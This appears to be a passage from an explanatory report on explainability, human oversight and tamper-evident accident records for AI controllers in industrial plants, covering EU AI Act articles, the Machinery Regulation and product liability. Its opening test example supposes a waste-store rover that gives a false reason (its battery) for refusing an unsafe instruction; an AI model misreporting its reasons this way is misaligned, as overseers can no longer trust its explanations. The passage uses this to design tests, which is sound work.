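In 2024, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. The care they call for depends on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. EASA takes a similar approach, but the joint paper has no numbered list of explanation objectives like EASA's, so a nuclear operator has to write its own test for explanations.

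For example, an inspector could give the waste-store rover 100 instructions, half of which would take it too close to a drum. The rover should refuse exactly those 50 and name the distance rule each time. It would fail the test if it gave its battery as the reason for one of the refusals, even though it had stayed where it was.

### What EU law requires

Transparency and oversight are two of the seven themes in the expert guidelines behind the AI Act, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). The Act's rules on both apply to high-risk systems. AI used in critical infrastructure is on the Act's high-risk list only if it serves as a safety component in areas such as road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. The tower's controller saves steam,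 and a separate interlock protects the vessel, so the controller may well fall outside both categories.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must provide instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" makes it hard to read the article as a duty to build an explainer into every system.

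Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override and stop the system. The article does not prescribe any test, but a plant could give its operators the two-part test and use the results as evidence that they can do this. Leue and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

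Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses its heating because of an AI system's decision cannot use it to find out why, and neither can a family living downwind of the tower. A factory worker taken off a shift by a fatigue monitor may have a stronger claim, because the Act also lists some systems that allocate work or monitor employees. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes further duties to explain decisions under EU and British data protection law, but these too concern decisions about individuals.

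The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its rules were to cover the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers were revising the timetable in 2026, so a company planning an installation should check the dates in the current legal text.

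The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more direct. Where relevant, designers must make machines with "self-evolving" behaviour communicate to operators what they will do and why. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near, an independent body must assess it. The machine must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The regulation limits the data's use to proving conformity to national authorities, so it does not give an injured worker access to it. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

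### Records that survive an accident

An investigator needs to know what the system received, what it did and what the people around it saw. Under EASA's guidance, recording should start no later than the AI system does, and investigators should be able to use the records to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs. The records should also show when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. On aircraft, the memory holding the records must survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. EASA notes that a separate recorder is often preferable to having the AI system store the data itself.

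In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Luckcuck and colleagues compare their rover's Central Executive to this proposal. However, a recorder used for investigations should be separate from the component that makes the decisions, so that one fault or fire cannot destroy both.

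The record must also be hard to alter. A common method calculates a short code, *h*, for each new entry, *r*, from the entry and the previous code:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *rₙ*)

*H* is a hash function, which produces a completely different code if anyone changes even one character. Changing the temperature recorded at ten past three would therefore change every later code. The plant has to send the latest code regularly to somebody outside, such as an insurer or a regulator, because otherwise an employee could alter an entry and recalculate the codes. The method exposes changes after recording, but it cannot detect a false thermometer reading or a signal that nobody recorded.

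### What a court has to decide

EASA's guidance on accident records deals with official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. A court deciding on compensation has to assign responsibility, so it asks different questions of the same records. Buiten and colleagues argue that explanations should match the facts that the law requires an injured person to prove. Suppose steam injures a contractor near the tower:

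| Legal question | What has to be proved | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the product defective? | It was less safe than people were entitled to expect | Whether training included failed thermometers, and how often the same controller failed at other plants |
| Was the operator or plant at fault? | Somebody breached a duty of care | What the display showed, when it appeared, and whether the operator could override the controller |
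| Did the defect or fault cause the harm? | It contributed to the injury | A repeat of the event in a simulator with the correct temperature reading |

For the second question, courts may need what Buiten and colleagues call "second-order explanations", accounts of the explanations users received before and during the accident. A plant should therefore store the exact message on the operator's screen as well as the data behind it. If the message gave the temperature reading as fact, the operator can argue that there was no reason to doubt it, but that argument is weaker if the message also showed a conflicting reading from a second thermometer.

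Repeating the event in a simulator can support a claim about what caused it, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. A simulation may reliably show that the controller would have left the valve open if the thermometer had worked. Showing that the contractor would then have escaped injury also requires an accurate model of the plant. Buiten and colleagues caution that current methods based on changing inputs do not reliably separate causes from correlations.

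It may be enough for a court to establish that the maker never tested the controller with a failed thermometer, even without a full account of the controller's reasoning. Buiten and colleagues argue that makers should not escape responsibility by saying nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did, and should have to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability. They also suggest that a product might count as defective if the maker could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. That would give makers a legal reason to compare their neural networks with readable controllers before selling a product.

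The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

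### Trade secrets and explanations that protect the maker

A supplier may refuse to reveal a controller's internal parameters because competitors could copy them. Investigators can mostly work around this, because they can repeat an event without seeing the parameters. The supplier can supervise while an investigator feeds the recorded inputs into the version of the controller that was running and reads its outputs. The purchase contract has to require the supplier to keep every version that has run in the plant, so that the right one is available to test.

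Courts can also examine secrets in private. In a 2025 case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person affected may see. The court also held that disclosing a complex formula would not be enough of an explanation. The ruling concerned personal data, so it does not directly cover industrial accidents, but the Product Liability Directive also lets courts protect secrets while they examine evidence.

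The maker's stake in what the explanation contains is harder to deal with than secrecy. The company that sells the controller usually also writes the software that explains it, and may be a defendant after an accident. The explanation "The controller responded correctly to the temperature reading supplied by the plant" could be true and still leave out that the maker never trained the controller on failed thermometers. It would pass a test of faithfulness while directing attention away from the maker and towards the plant's maintenance staff.

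Makers also have a reason to record as little as possible, because a detailed log can become evidence against them. The presumption that a product is defective if its maker refuses to disclose evidence weakens this incentive, but a court cannot order the disclosure of data that nobody collected. Buyers can insist, before they sign the contract, that the system keep these records. They can also choose the test events and keep them secret so that the supplier cannot tune the explanations to the test.
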